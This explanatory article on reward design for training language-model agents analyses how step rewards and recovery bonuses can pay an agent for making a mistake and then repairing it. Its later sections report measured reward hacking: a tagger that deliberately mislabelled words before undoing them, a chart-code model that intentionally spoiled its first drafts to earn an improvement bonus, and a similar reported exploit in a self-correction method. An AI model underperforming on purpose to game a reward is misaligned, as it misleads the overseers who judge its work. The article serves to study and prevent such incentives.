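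2. A program checks that the quotation really appears there, and discards the entry if it doesn't.
3. The method estimates a price for each type of error by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. Errors that are more common in the failures cost more.
4. The prices determine a total penalty $P$ for the attempt, which is always smaller than the difference in reward between success and failure. The method divides the penalty among the steps with errors:

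$$\delta_t = P\,\frac{h_t}{\sum_r h_r}$$

Here $h_t$ is the total price of the errors at step $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the amount taken from that step's reward.

The agent can't learn to hide its errors in any direct way, because reinforcement learning doesn't update the tokens of the diagnosis.

In the web shop, a good diagnosis would penalize only the wrong click. The agent gets no bonus for going back, so it gains nothing by making a mistake in order to repair it. A success with a repaired error scores lower than one without errors. Such penalties were common in ALFWorld, the set of household tasks, where 62% of successful attempts during training received one.

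A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 91.0% of unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks. From the same starting point, GRPO reached 71.6%, and a GRPO variant that also compares actions taken in similar situations reached 80.6%. On questions that needed only a few searches, the method did slightly worse than both of them. Each result comes from a single training run.

Separate penalties for each type of error also allow a more careful treatment of repeated visits than a fixed penalty for loops. In one failed attempt, an agent looking for a lettuce returned to a fridge it had already searched. That step received 82% of the attempt's penalty because the agent had forgotten what it had searched, which Zhu and colleagues treat as a distinct type of error. An agent that returned to a page to correct a mistake would not have made that error. The penalty for this kind of forgetting was initially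 zero, but it became the largest for any error type once training began.

The diagnosis is the weak point, because checking a quotation proves that the agent wrote those words or received that observation at that step, but not that the step was a mistake. Zhu and colleagues asked a separate language model to pick the decisive error in each of 300 failed attempts. The largest penalty fell on exactly that step in 82 of them, far more than the 21 for the GRPO variant, but it usually fell on a different step.

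In one successful attempt, the agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It tried three times to heat the tomato, with no effect, and then assumed it was hot. Before finishing, it examined the tomato and found it was still cold. It then heated the tomato properly and completed the task.

The total penalty was 5.52, on a scale where success scores 10. About 89% of it fell on the three failed attempts at heating, which is reasonable. But 0.56 fell on the examination, the step that revealed the mistake. The diagnosis may have reflected the false belief the agent still held at that point, and the method penalizes the whole step, including the action. Zhu and colleagues chose this case by hand, so it doesn't show how common such penalties are. If they were common, training would discourage the agent from checking its work.

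## When does a step reward pay an agent for going wrong and coming back?

A reward equal to the change in the agent's chance of success would credit going back from the wrong order. But an agent can only go back after going wrong, so the total reward for going wrong and coming back matters more than the reward for coming back alone. If an agent gets more reward by leaving a good state and returning than by staying there, training will reinforce the mistake.

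The table compares three ways to turn the chance of success into a step reward. None of them needs a separate outcome reward, because the chance of success ends at 1 or 0.

| Action | Chance of success afterwards | Pay every change | Pay only the gains | Pay only for a new best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order list | 0.70 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Open the wrong order | 0.40 | −0.30 | 0 | 0 |
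| Go back to the list | 0.70 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Open the right order | 0.80 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Save the new address | 1.00 | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| **Total with the detour** | | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| **Total without it** | | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A step reward that counts only gains adds 0.30 for the detour, and the agent could repeat the detour for another 0.30 each time. If the reward also counts losses, the wrong click and the repair cancel out.

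Rewarding only a new best score also removes the gain from going wrong and coming back, since returning to 0.70 only matches what the agent had already reached. But this rule never penalizes a drop in score. An agent that opens the right order and then saves a mistyped address keeps the 0.20 it had earned, whereas it would end at −0.60 if every change counted.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Their answer was potential-based shaping. The developer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, the potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from $s$ to the next state $s'$:

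$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ now applies once for each step of delay, and a value of 1 means no discounting. The potential is zero after the attempt ends.

To see why this works, add up the shaping terms over an attempt that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

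Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last remain, and the last is zero. The agent can't choose where it starts, so shaping lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for tasks with a step limit, where the potential may also depend on the step number.

When $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is the value, each step's reward is the change in value. Saving the address then has a reward of 1 for the outcome minus the previous page's value of 0.80, which gives the +0.20 in the table.

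Ng and colleagues also showed that an extra reward of any other form may favour a worse policy, unless one knows more about the environment. Klassen's lecture slides on their work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), illustrate this with a cyclist who loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 at the goal. Suppose a developer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so riding back and forth gains 1 point per round trip and eventually scores more than reaching the goal. If the developer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the round trip loses 2 points, the same as without the extra rewards. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for approaching the goal without penalizing it for moving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

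### Discounting and the detour

With a discount factor of 0.9, the shaping terms seem to penalize the detour in the web shop. Opening the wrong order earns 0.9 × 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.34, and going back earns 0.9 × 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.23. Counted from the list, the second term comes one step later:

$$-0.34 + 0.9 \times 0.23 = -0.133$$

The later shaping terms offset exactly this amount. On the direct route, opening the right order earns +0.02 and saving the address earns −0.80, which together come to 0.02 − 0.9 × 0.80 = −0.70. After the detour, the same two terms arrive two steps later and shrink to 0.81 × (−0.70) = −0.567, so the loss is 0.133 smaller. The shaping terms from the list onward therefore total −0.70 on both routes.

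The detour lowers the agent's return, but only because the outcome reward arrives later. From the list, a success is worth 0.90 by the direct route and 0.729 with the detour.

According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), the guarantee requires the shaping to use the same discount as the return, and the potential to be zero at the end. If a developer computed the shaping terms with a discount of 0.9 but added up the rewards without discounting them, each round trip would lower the agent's total reward by 0.11, and no later step would make up the loss.

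The potential may also depend on the agent's history. Rewarding the agent for each new best value is nearly an example, with the best value so far as the potential. The guarantee doesn't cover this scheme because it doesn't subtract that potential at the end of the episode.

### Why only differences are neutral

A theorem from November 2026 shows how little choice there is. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, train agents that gather evidence from a series of images. A program checks which subgoals the agent has met, and the score is the share it has verified. They consider any step reward $F(\varphi,\psi)$ that depends only on the score before the step, $\varphi$, and the score after it, $\psi$. Such a reward is loop-neutral if it totals zero over every sequence of scores that ends where it began. They prove that this holds exactly when

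$$F(\varphi,\psi) = h(\psi) - h(\varphi)$$

for some function $h$. One direction is the cancellation above. The other takes three loops:

1. Staying at 0 must earn nothing, so $F(0,0) = 0$.
2. Define $h(x)$ as the reward for going from 0 to $x$. Going from 0 to $x$ and back must earn nothing, so the way back earns $-h(x)$.
3. Going from 0 to $\varphi$, then to $\psi$, then back to 0 must earn nothing, so $h(\varphi) + F(\varphi,\psi) - h(\psi) = 0$.

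Any other reward based on these two scores adds up to more or less than zero over some loop. If the total is never positive, an agent can't farm the reward, so a developer who just wants to prevent farming has more freedom than the theorem suggests. Chen and colleagues use this freedom by rewarding the change in the score minus a fixed penalty for each error, equal to an average subgoal's share. An agent that loses progress and regains it gets no net reward for the progress and is still penalized for the errors. But only malformed actions, failed checks and wrong answers count as errors. If a click opened the wrong order without breaking any rule, the agent would lose reward only for the lost progress, and would regain it by going back.

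Their score also counts a subgoal only while everything it depends on is valid. If an agent corrupts a record that three other verified subgoals depend on, it loses the share of the score for all four, and it regains that share by restoring the record.

A common alternative is to use the score itself as the reward at every step. In the web shop, that would give the direct attempt 0.70 + 0.80 + 1.00 = 2.50 and the attempt with the detour 3.60. It can also give a higher total to an agent that never finishes. In a ten-step task with five subgoals, an agent that meets four subgoals on the first step and then waits receives 8.0, while one that progresses steadily and finishes at the last step receives 5.5.

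Chen and colleagues compared the two rewards on a 3-billion-parameter model. The model fully completed 25.8% of 500 episodes when they rewarded the change in the score, 22.6% when they rewarded the score itself at every step, and 23.8% with no progress reward. The gap between 25.8% and 22.6% is probably real, but it doesn't show whether the agents were losing and regaining progress or just keeping it. The gap between 22.6% and 23.8% is only six episodes and could easily be chance.

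### When a recovery bonus makes an error pay

A recovery bonus is not a difference of scores, so an agent may profit from it. Suppose an error lowers the expected reward by $c$, compared with the right action. The agent then has a chance $p$ of earning a bonus $b$ after $k$ more steps. The error pays when

$$\gamma^k\,p\,b > c$$

SCoRe avoids this by setting the discount between its two attempts to zero, so the left side is always zero.

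In the web shop, without a discount, opening the wrong order instead of the right one costs 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The agent notices half the time, so a bonus that it can earn only once must exceed 0.80 to make the error worthwhile. That seems like a comfortable margin, but it disappears as the agent gets better at noticing. If it notices with probability $n$, the cost of the wrong click is

$$c = \frac{0.7\,(1-n)}{1-0.25\,n}$$

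| Chance of noticing | Value of the wrong order's page | Cost of the wrong click | Bonus above which the error pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 90% | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus of 0.10 is harmless at first, but once the agent notices its mistakes about nine times in ten, it can earn more reward by going wrong and coming back. A developer who checked only the original agent would wrongly conclude that the bonus was safe.

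A bonus that the agent can earn repeatedly is much worse. If a task allows 30 actions, an agent that always notices its mistake can open the wrong order and go back 13 times, then still complete the task. With a bonus of 0.10 each time it goes back, it earns 2.30 instead of 1.00.

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) study reward functions written by language models, mostly for small grid-world games. They note that an agent can't collect a one-time bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which trajectory earns the most reward, while repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts. Their automatic check for this kind of problem flags a training run if the average reward is above 0.5 but fewer than 20% of attempts succeed. It would miss the agent in the shop, which completes its task every time.

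### Errors that cost nothing

The last row of the table shows that errors can also persist without a bonus. When the agent always notices its mistake and going back carries no penalty, the list and the wrong order's page have the same value, so opening the wrong order, going back and opening the right order each produce a change of zero. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the wrong page, though once there it should still go back, because pressing on would lower its chance of success to 0.10.

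The outcome reward alone has the same weakness, since in Liu and colleagues' formula it doesn't discourage an action that adds no risk of failure. Potential-based shaping doesn't fix this, because it preserves the ranking of policies, including ties. An agent that always corrects a particular mistake may therefore keep making it indefinitely.

A small penalty per step restores the incentive to avoid detours. At 0.01 per action, a detour of two extra actions lowers the total reward by 0.02. A discount factor of 0.99 has a similar effect, since two extra actions reduce an expected reward of 0.80 to 0.784. In either case, a recovery bonus larger than about 0.02 would again give the agent more reward for making an error and recovering than for avoiding it. A penalty per step also applies equally to wasted clicks and useful checks.

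The value also leaves out any harm that the outcome reward doesn't measure. If the wrong order belonged to another customer, opening it could expose private information even if the agent left at once. A developer who wants to discourage this needs to add a separate penalty for it.

### Progress rewards for language-model agents

*AgentPRM* builds the change in value into the training of a process reward model. The developers argue that agents' actions rarely have a clear-cut correctness, since an agent that clicks the wrong button can often use the back button. Besides the term for predicting the chance of success after each action, the model's loss has a second term, which compares each change in that prediction from one action to the next with the change in the training labels:

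$$L_A = \left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1})\right]^2$$

Here $M_t$ is the prediction after action $t$ and $\hat{Q}_t$ is the label. Removing this second term lowered performance on agent tasks. The developers also used the reward model to train a 3-billion-parameter agent on two text-based tasks, and the agent improved more steadily than with other reward models. These experiments measure overall performance and don't measure recovery separately.

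The labels come from whole attempts combined with the model's own predictions. The developers compare them with labels from the lenient sampling rule, which samples 16 continuations per action and accepts any success. In the widest search on WebShop, the simulated online store, the agent succeeded 76.0% of the time with the developers' labels and 70.5% with the lenient ones. The lenient rule would artificially make the penalty for the wrong click vanish, because it nearly always gives that click the same label as the right one.

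A progress score can also penalize a necessary detour. In *AgentPRM*'s example, an agent must visit a login page before it can post a comment. Suppose a score based on distance from the comment page falls by 0.20 when the agent leaves and rises by 0.20 when it returns. If training credits each action with all later rewards, the two changes cancel and the agent still learns to log in. If training credits each action only with its own step reward, the agent learns not to log in. An accurate estimate of the chance of success would avoid this problem, because it wouldn't fall when the agent goes to log in. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent the problem when an agent trains on each step separately, because its guarantee applies to total return.

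Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, use potential differences in this separate way and state that the guarantee doesn't hold. They estimate a state's value by averaging the returns from all visits to it in a group of attempts. An action in a failed attempt can therefore get credit if it led to a state from which other attempts succeeded, and a repair needn't be penalized for a later mistake. They then compare each change in value with the others from the same state and divide by the standard deviation. With accurate values, the wrong click in the shop would get −1.73 and going back would get +1.00. These no longer cancel, but the wrong click still isn't rewarded, because the +1.00 goes only to the step back.

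### A score that remains at the end

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, use progress rewards to train agents on long computing tasks, such as rebuilding a database from messy sales records. They construct each task from a hidden correct solution, so a program can compare the agent's files with the right intermediate results after every turn. The score $\Phi$ rises as the agent completes parts of the work and falls if it damages them. The total reward for an attempt is

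$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where the first term is 1 if the agent submits a correct solution and 0 otherwise, and $\Phi(s_T)$ is the final score. An agent that overwrites a correct table and then restores it earns the same as one that never touched it. Each turn gets credit for all later rewards, so damage that the agent fully repairs earns no penalty. The repair itself does get extra credit. If one attempt has fallen to 0.40 when the others stand at 0.70, and all end in the same place, its next turn gets 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075 more than theirs.

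The final score is a deliberate departure from potential-based shaping, which would set the final potential to zero and give all the failed attempts in a group the same total. GRPO provides no training signal when the totals in a group are equal, and if each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail 66% of the time. In one test on a database task, all 192 attempts earned zero for the outcome, but the final scores differed within each of the 24 groups.

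The drawback is that training can favour a less successful policy. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end with an average score of 0.90, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures average 0.10. Their expected rewards are 0.33 and 0.27. Hu and colleagues show that this can happen only when the success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. When every attempt in a group fails, the reward depends only on the score, so the score must be accurate. Their automatic checks include 14 attempts to game the score, all of which must score zero.

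With this reward, a 9-billion-parameter model solved two of 18 long tasks (11%) in at least one of five tries, compared with one (6%) when the reward at each turn was the score itself. Rewarding the score itself also produced longer attempts, and more of them ran out of space before submitting. This fits the theory, but that version also stopped crediting actions for later rewards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding changes in the score.

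### What breaks the guarantee

An inaccurate potential doesn't by itself let an agent increase its total reward by making errors. Müller and Kudenko (2026) rely on this to train simulated robots in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small model compares pairs of images to judge which is closer to the goal, and its mistakes should only slow learning. Suppose a noisy model in the web shop rates the list at 0.70 on the first visit and 0.78 on the second. Going back earns 0.38 instead of 0.30, but opening the right order then earns 0.02 instead of 0.10, so the total is still 0.40. Chen and colleagues prove the same for errors in their score, but warn that such errors can still distort the credit for neighbouring actions.

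This works only if the developer records one score per visit and uses it for both arriving and leaving. If the model scores the list again as the agent leaves and gives 0.70, the extra 0.08 remains. Random errors of this kind average out. But an agent whose own text influences the score could learn to raise it on arrival, and would then gain reward from each round trip.

Scores that change during training are also safe under the same condition. Müller and Kudenko, who keep improving their potential throughout training, cite a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds. But if the potential is the agent's own value, the penalty for a wrong click shrinks from 0.30 to zero as the agent learns to notice it. A developer could freeze the original agent's values and credit each action only with its own step reward. The wrong click would then always receive −0.30, but the values would become outdated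 as the agent changed.

Clipping does the most damage. A developer who sets negative step rewards to zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration, rewards gains without penalizing losses. If the agent gets no other reward and each action is credited with all the reward that follows, opening the right order from the list earns 0.26 on average and opening the wrong one earns 0.33, even though the agent fails to notice the error half the time. Limiting the size of both gains and losses can have the same effect. If step rewards are limited to between -0.10 and 0.10, an agent that would otherwise lose 0.30 in one step and regain it in three equal steps ends with a net reward of 0.20.

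## Have trained systems learned to make mistakes in order to correct them?

Some trained systems have learned to make mistakes in order to correct them, but there is little published evidence of it. Two studies measured the behaviour, one in a small system that tags words and the other in a model that writes code for charts. A third reports it but gives no figures. None of these systems was an agent working through a long task in a browser or file system, and there seems to be no published case of such an agent doing this. The two measured cases are still relevant to agents because the developers rewarded corrections and used training methods that credit each action with later rewards, as most methods for agents do.

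### A word tagger with an undo action

In *Dependency Parsing with Backtracking using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dary, Petit and Nasr (2022) trained small neural networks to read sentences one word at a time. A tagger labels each word with its part of speech, and a parser works out which other word it depends on. The researchers hid upcoming words from the networks because they eventually want to model how readers' eyes jump back when a sentence surprises them. In "the old man the boat", for example, "man" looks like a noun until the second "the" shows that it must be a verb.

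The networks therefore have an action called BACK. When a network reaches a new word, it first chooses whether to use BACK. If it does, its work on the previous word is undone, and it processes that word again with the new word also available. A limit of one BACK per word prevents endless loops.

Dary and colleagues trained the networks with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward that will follow each action. A correct tag earns 0 and a wrong one earns −1. The reward for BACK depends on $E$, the total penalty for the actions it undoes:

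$$\varphi(E) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } E = 0 \\ \ln(E+1) & \text{if } E > 0 \end{cases}$$

The reward for going back is −1 if nothing was wrong and ln 2, or about 0.69, after one wrong tag. The researchers wanted the reward to grow slowly with the size of the error. They warned that too much reward for BACK would encourage the system to make errors in order to correct them.

In French, the tagger behaved as hoped. BACK made up about 1% of its actions, and 68% of BACK actions followed an error. In German and Russian, the tagger learned to label ordinary words as punctuation, then go back and correct the labels.

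| | English | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| BACK as a share of all actions | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Share of BACK actions that followed an error (precision) | 72.9% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Share of errors that the tagger went back to (recall) | 45.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |
| Words tagged wrongly at first | 6.9% | 16.6% | 16.5% |
| Words tagged wrongly in the end | 5.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Words tagged wrongly by a tagger trained without BACK | 6.5% | 2.7% | 2.1% |

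The clearest sign that these errors were deliberate is the rate of first-try errors, calculated by dividing the paper's error counts by the number of words. The English tagger made about as many first-try errors as one trained without BACK, while the German tagger made six times as many and the Russian tagger eight times as many.

Final accuracy did not reveal this. BACK removed 22% to 23% of the remaining errors in all three languages, whether or not the tagger had learned to make errors in order to correct them. Precision and recall looked excellent in German and Russian, because obvious errors are easy to detect. A developer who judged the taggers by how well they caught their own mistakes would have picked the German and Russian ones, which had learned this behavior.

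Dary and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the amount of training data. The German training set had 2.75 million words and the Russian one 870,000, compared with 364,000 for French, the next largest. When they reduced the training data, the behaviour disappeared. They suggest that more data gives the tagger more opportunities to develop complex strategies. But if the number of passes over the data stayed the same, more data also meant more training steps, so the cause may have been longer training. The parser also made deliberate errors, but less often.

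### What the tagger gained

An excessive reward for BACK doesn't appear to explain the behavior. A recovery bonus makes an error worthwhile only if it exceeds the penalty for the error, and this one never did. A wrong tag loses 1 and going back gains only 0.69, for a net loss of 0.31. Larger errors also lose reward overall, because the reward for going back, $\ln(E+1)$, is always smaller than the penalty, $E$.

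A deliberate error does give the tagger a look at the next word. Dary and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their rewards. If the tagger labels a word correctly and then goes back, it loses 1. If it labels the word wrongly and then goes back, it loses

$$1 - \ln 2 \approx 0.31$$

So a deliberate error is the cheaper way to look ahead.

The rewards may also explain why the tagger used the punctuation label. Going back after a genuine guess earns 0.69 if the guess was wrong and loses 1 if it was right, so the expected reward is negative unless the guess is at least 59% likely to be wrong. A punctuation label on a noun is certain to be wrong. Dary and colleagues likewise suspect the tagger used this error because it is easy to detect.

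None of this explains how often the tagger did it. Giving up 0.31 of reward to look ahead is worthwhile only if seeing the next word lowers the risk of a wrong tag by more than 31 percentage points. At most about 9% of German words can have carried a risk that high, because the tagger without BACK mislabelled only 2.7% of them. But the tagger with BACK made first-try errors on an additional 14% of words. It must have lost reward on many of those, perhaps because its estimates of future reward were inaccurate. Dary and colleagues say the reason is not clear.

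They propose lowering the reward for BACK as the training set grows. This would increase the net penalty for deliberate errors. If correcting an error earned no reward, looking ahead would incur a penalty of 1 either way. Lowering the reward would also weaken the tagger's incentive to correct unintentional mistakes.

### A chart model that spoiled its first draft

The best evidence from a language model comes from training with a much simpler reward. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Python code that reproduces a chart given as an image. The model writes a first draft, receives the resulting image or an error message, and writes a second draft.

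In one set of experiments, they used GRPO with a single reward for both drafts:

$$R = r_2 + w\,r_1 + \eta\,\mathbb{1}[r_2 > r_1]$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the two drafts, between 0 and 1, and $w$ is the weight on the first. The last term adds a bonus of $\eta$ if the second draft scores higher than the first. The table shows test-set scores, out of 100, for how closely the text, colours, layout and chart type match the original.

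| Reward | First drafts that ran | First-draft score | Second-draft score | Charts improved | Code repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second draft only | 91.8% | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Second draft, plus 0.1 for improving | 64.5% | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| The same, plus half the first draft's score | 96.5% | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |

With the bonus, more than a third of the first drafts failed to run. Even when both drafts produced a chart, the second scored about 10 points higher than the first. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model was exploiting the reward by intentionally writing very poor first drafts.

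Training with the bonus made the model's first drafts worse than they were before reinforcement learning, when they scored 75.2, so slower improvement can't explain this. Its second drafts were slightly better than those of the model trained without the bonus, so the final result looked fine, as it did with the tagger.

With $w$ at zero, a poor first draft doesn't lower the reward as long as the second is good, so a bonus of any size makes a poor first draft worthwhile. SCoRe's first answers showed no sign of sabotage despite a bonus a hundred times as large, probably because that bonus applies only to the second answer.

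Counting half the first draft's score stopped the sabotage but didn't completely remove the incentive for it. Lowering the first score by 0.02 would lose 0.01 and could still gain a bonus of 0.10, so any drop smaller than 0.20 could increase the total reward. The model didn't learn to do this, probably because it was bad at making small improvements. Before reinforcement learning, its revisions of working charts made them slightly worse on average. It could get the bonus reliably only by starting from a clearly bad draft, which now lost more reward than the bonus added. With this reward, the model went back to repeating its first draft more than half the time.

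These results are strong because the first two versions differ only in the bonus. However, the results come from one model and one task, and the study doesn't describe the spoiled drafts.

Researchers continue to propose rewards of this kind. *M3-AD* (2026), which trains models to spot anomalies in images of industrial products, has a separate reward for reflection that is positive only when reflection corrects a wrong first judgement. The reward is negative when the model reflects on a judgement that was already right, and more negative if the model changes that judgement to a wrong one. This discourages pointless reflection, but because the only possible judgements are normal and anomalous, a model that recognises an anomaly could easily earn the positive reward by saying "normal" first and then correcting itself. Whether training would reinforce this depends on the other rewards and on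 whether the first judgement gets credit for the correction.

### First answers under challenge

Abbasloo and Cheng describe a similar exploit in Self-Disagreement, their method for training a model to argue against its own answers. The method rewards the model for correcting a flawed first answer, so a model could make its first answer worse to have something to correct. They write that this exploit "is real and has been observed in this codebase", but they don't say which model did it, under which version of the reward, or how much worse its answers became. Their report is credible, since they had reason to look for the exploit, but it isn't a measurement.

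They ran three checks on the models in their paper:

- First-answer accuracy didn't fall, compared with other versions at the same point in training.
- The models didn't simply adopt the challenger's answer more often. The final answer matched the challenger's 69% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, and 39% to 42% of the time in the versions that also rewarded a correct ruling on the challenge.
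- Fewer than 2% of answers were badly formatted, except for first answers from one model trained with SCoRe. The models were therefore not gaining reward through malformed output.

The first check is the most relevant, but it can't show that no deliberate errors occurred. Training raised first-answer accuracy in every version, so a model could get some answers wrong on purpose and still improve overall. A comparison with models trained only to answer correctly is more informative, because those models had no reason to get the first answer wrong. On nine public benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's first-answer accuracy averaged 55.6% with Self-Disagreement and 54.1% with accuracy training. For Gemma-2 9B, the averages were 36.9% and 37.0%. If deliberate errors remained, there can't have been many, unless Self-Disagreement also improved the other answers enough to offset them.

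Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that their checks are one-sided. A model that stubbornly refused valid challenges would pass all three.

One of their other experiments shows that a model doesn't always exploit an incentive to fail first. In this version of the reward, a right first answer earned only 0.5, and correcting an error without the challenger's help earned an extra 0.3. A model that was right throughout and ruled correctly on the challenge earned

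$$0.5 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.9$$

If both the first answer and the challenger's answer were wrong, and the model then found the right one, it earned

$$2 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.7$$

After 150 training steps, the model's first answer was right on 231 of 327 questions, one fewer than with the main reward. This was a single run, and longer training might have changed the outcome. But the larger reward was also hard to obtain. In the main challenge test, the Qwen model trained with Self-Disagreement reached the right answer only about 4% of the time when both it and the challenger had been wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that the model already produces, so a model that rarely recovers from its errors has little chance to learn that failing first brings a larger reward. The chart model had many more chances, because its bonus required only a slightly better second draft.

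### Mistakes planted for a later turn

*AI Mistake Seeding*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that chatbots may be learning the same behaviour across a conversation, making an easy mistake in one message, correcting it in the next, and making another to correct later. The post offers no measurements to support this hypothesis.

The main objection, which the post itself raises, is that developers usually reward a chatbot only for its latest message. If graders prefer a corrected mistake to an answer that was right from the start, the model learns to correct mistakes it finds, but the message that contained the mistake gets no credit. Training would encourage the mistake only if the reward also reached that earlier message.

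It could do so directly if developers trained on the whole conversation. The post suggests this may be becoming more common as models learn to use tools, but calls it foolish. Training on the whole conversation is standard practice for agents trained with GRPO, and the chart model was also trained this way.

The reward could also reinforce mistakes indirectly, through repeated rounds of training on the model's own output. In the post's example, a model has four equally common tendencies. One is helpful, one makes small mistakes and corrects any it sees, and two are harmful. Suppose a grader keeps all the helpful responses, three quarters of the mistake-making ones and a quarter of the harmful ones, and the model trains on what is left. The mistake-making tendency grows from 25% of responses to 33%, although the helpful one grows faster, to 44%. If the model then writes the conversations for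 the next round, they contain more small mistakes, so the tendency to correct mistakes has more chances to be rewarded.

This indirect route has a weakness. Once mistakes have been planted, the helpful tendency can correct them without making any of its own, so repeated training would favour correcting mistakes over making them. Planting mistakes could spread only if it were tied to correcting them, for example because the model was better at spotting its own kind of mistake, or because the same changes to its weights produced both habits.

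The direct route is more plausible for agents, but an outcome reward alone wouldn't give an agent a reason to make the mistake. The grader would have to score a visible correction above a run with no mistakes. People respond to that incentive too. An anecdote accompanying the post describes a student who got a bad grade because their first draft had too few errors for the required proofreading stage. The student put typos into later drafts on purpose.

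## How can a repair be credited without making the error profitable?

A developer can make repair credit safer by tying it to the penalty for the error that made the repair necessary. Diao and colleagues do this in ECHO (Error-Chain-Aware Optimization), a method for training tool-using agents. ECHO keeps the outcome reward and adds small positive or negative corrections for individual actions. Setting these corrections requires identifying which actions caused an error, which only inherited it, and which repaired it.

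### Four kinds of event

In Diao and colleagues' main example, a user asks for item A and wants to pay only by gift card.

| Step | Action | Event | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Select item B, which has the identifier K72 | New error | Penalty |
| 2 | Check the stock of K72 | Inherited consequence | None |
| 3 | Keep using K72 after the mismatch becomes visible | Missed correction | Penalty |
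| 4 | Switch to item A | Successful correction | Credit |
| 5 | Pay by credit card | New error | Penalty |

A new error breaks a task requirement when the agent had already seen enough to avoid doing so. An inherited consequence carries an earlier error forward before any sign of that error has appeared. A missed correction leaves an error in place although the agent has seen the evidence and could have acted on it. A correction counts as successful only if the environment confirms that the repair worked.

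Steps 2 and 3 both use the wrong item, but the agent could not have known that at step 2. Penalizing step 2 would teach it not to check the stock. In another case, an agent searched its memory for where the user had started work in 2001. An earlier session had deleted the entry, and the agent could see no sign of this. The search was therefore reasonable, and the error was the deletion.

A judge that has read the whole attempt may count an action as a mistake because of information the agent received only later. ECHO therefore uses its judge, a language model that stays fixed during training, in two stages. The judge first reads the full attempt and proposes events, the links between them and the evidence for each repair. It then assesses up to eight actions one at a time, given only the action, the available tools and what the agent had seen by that point. Up to six of these actions come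 from the proposals, and at least two others are included to check for anything the first reading missed.

### Several causes of one consequence

Steps 1 and 3 both contributed to the wrong item being in the order. If each received the full penalty, the same damage would count twice, and an agent that missed five chances to correct the error would receive that penalty six times.

ECHO fixes the size of the damage first. Each requirement of the task has a weight, and the weights sum to one. Permanent damage counts in full and reversible damage counts half. If the item and the payment method are the only requirements, the wrong item counts as 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and steps 1 and 3 bear 0.125 each. Each faulty decision also carries a fixed charge. With ECHO's settings, the weight of step 1 is

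$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.125 \approx 0.34$$

before adjustments for how far the error spread and how many other errors the attempt contains.

The equal split is a convention, because when two errors come before a failure, we can't tell from a single record whether either one alone would have caused it or it took both. The self-diagnosis method in *My FAULT* also divides a fixed penalty among the steps with errors, but it gives the earliest one 1.5 times its usual weight. Two otherwise equal errors then split the penalty 60 to 40, which puts more blame on starting the trouble than on failing to stop it.

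### The repair budget

Let $D$ be the penalty for a new error, and $B$ the provisional credit for repairing it. If the agent caused the error itself, ECHO pays only

$$\min(B,\ \eta D)$$

where $\eta$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. Suppose the penalty is 0.20, the provisional credit is 0.30 and $\eta$ is 0.5. The agent gets 0.10 for the repair, so the error and the repair together come to −0.10. If several actions each repair part of the damage, they share the 0.10. Missed corrections add penalties of their own but don't enlarge the budget.

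ECHO gives an agent the full 0.30 credit for recovering from an error with an outside cause, such as a server failure. The environment's records must confirm that cause, and the agent can earn credit for only one recovery per incident. If the cause is unknown, the agent gets no credit.

One might expect any fraction below 1 to be safe, but the training algorithm requires a wider margin. It multiplies each correction by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and limits the effect of that ratio. With ECHO's limit of 20%, a credit can count for up to 1.2 times its size, and a penalty for as little as 0.8 times. The fraction must therefore satisfy

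$$\eta \le \frac{1-0.2}{1+0.2} \approx 0.67$$

In the worst case, the repair above counts as 0.12 and the error as −0.16, so their sum is still negative. At a fraction of 0.9, the repair would count as 0.216 and the sum would be positive.

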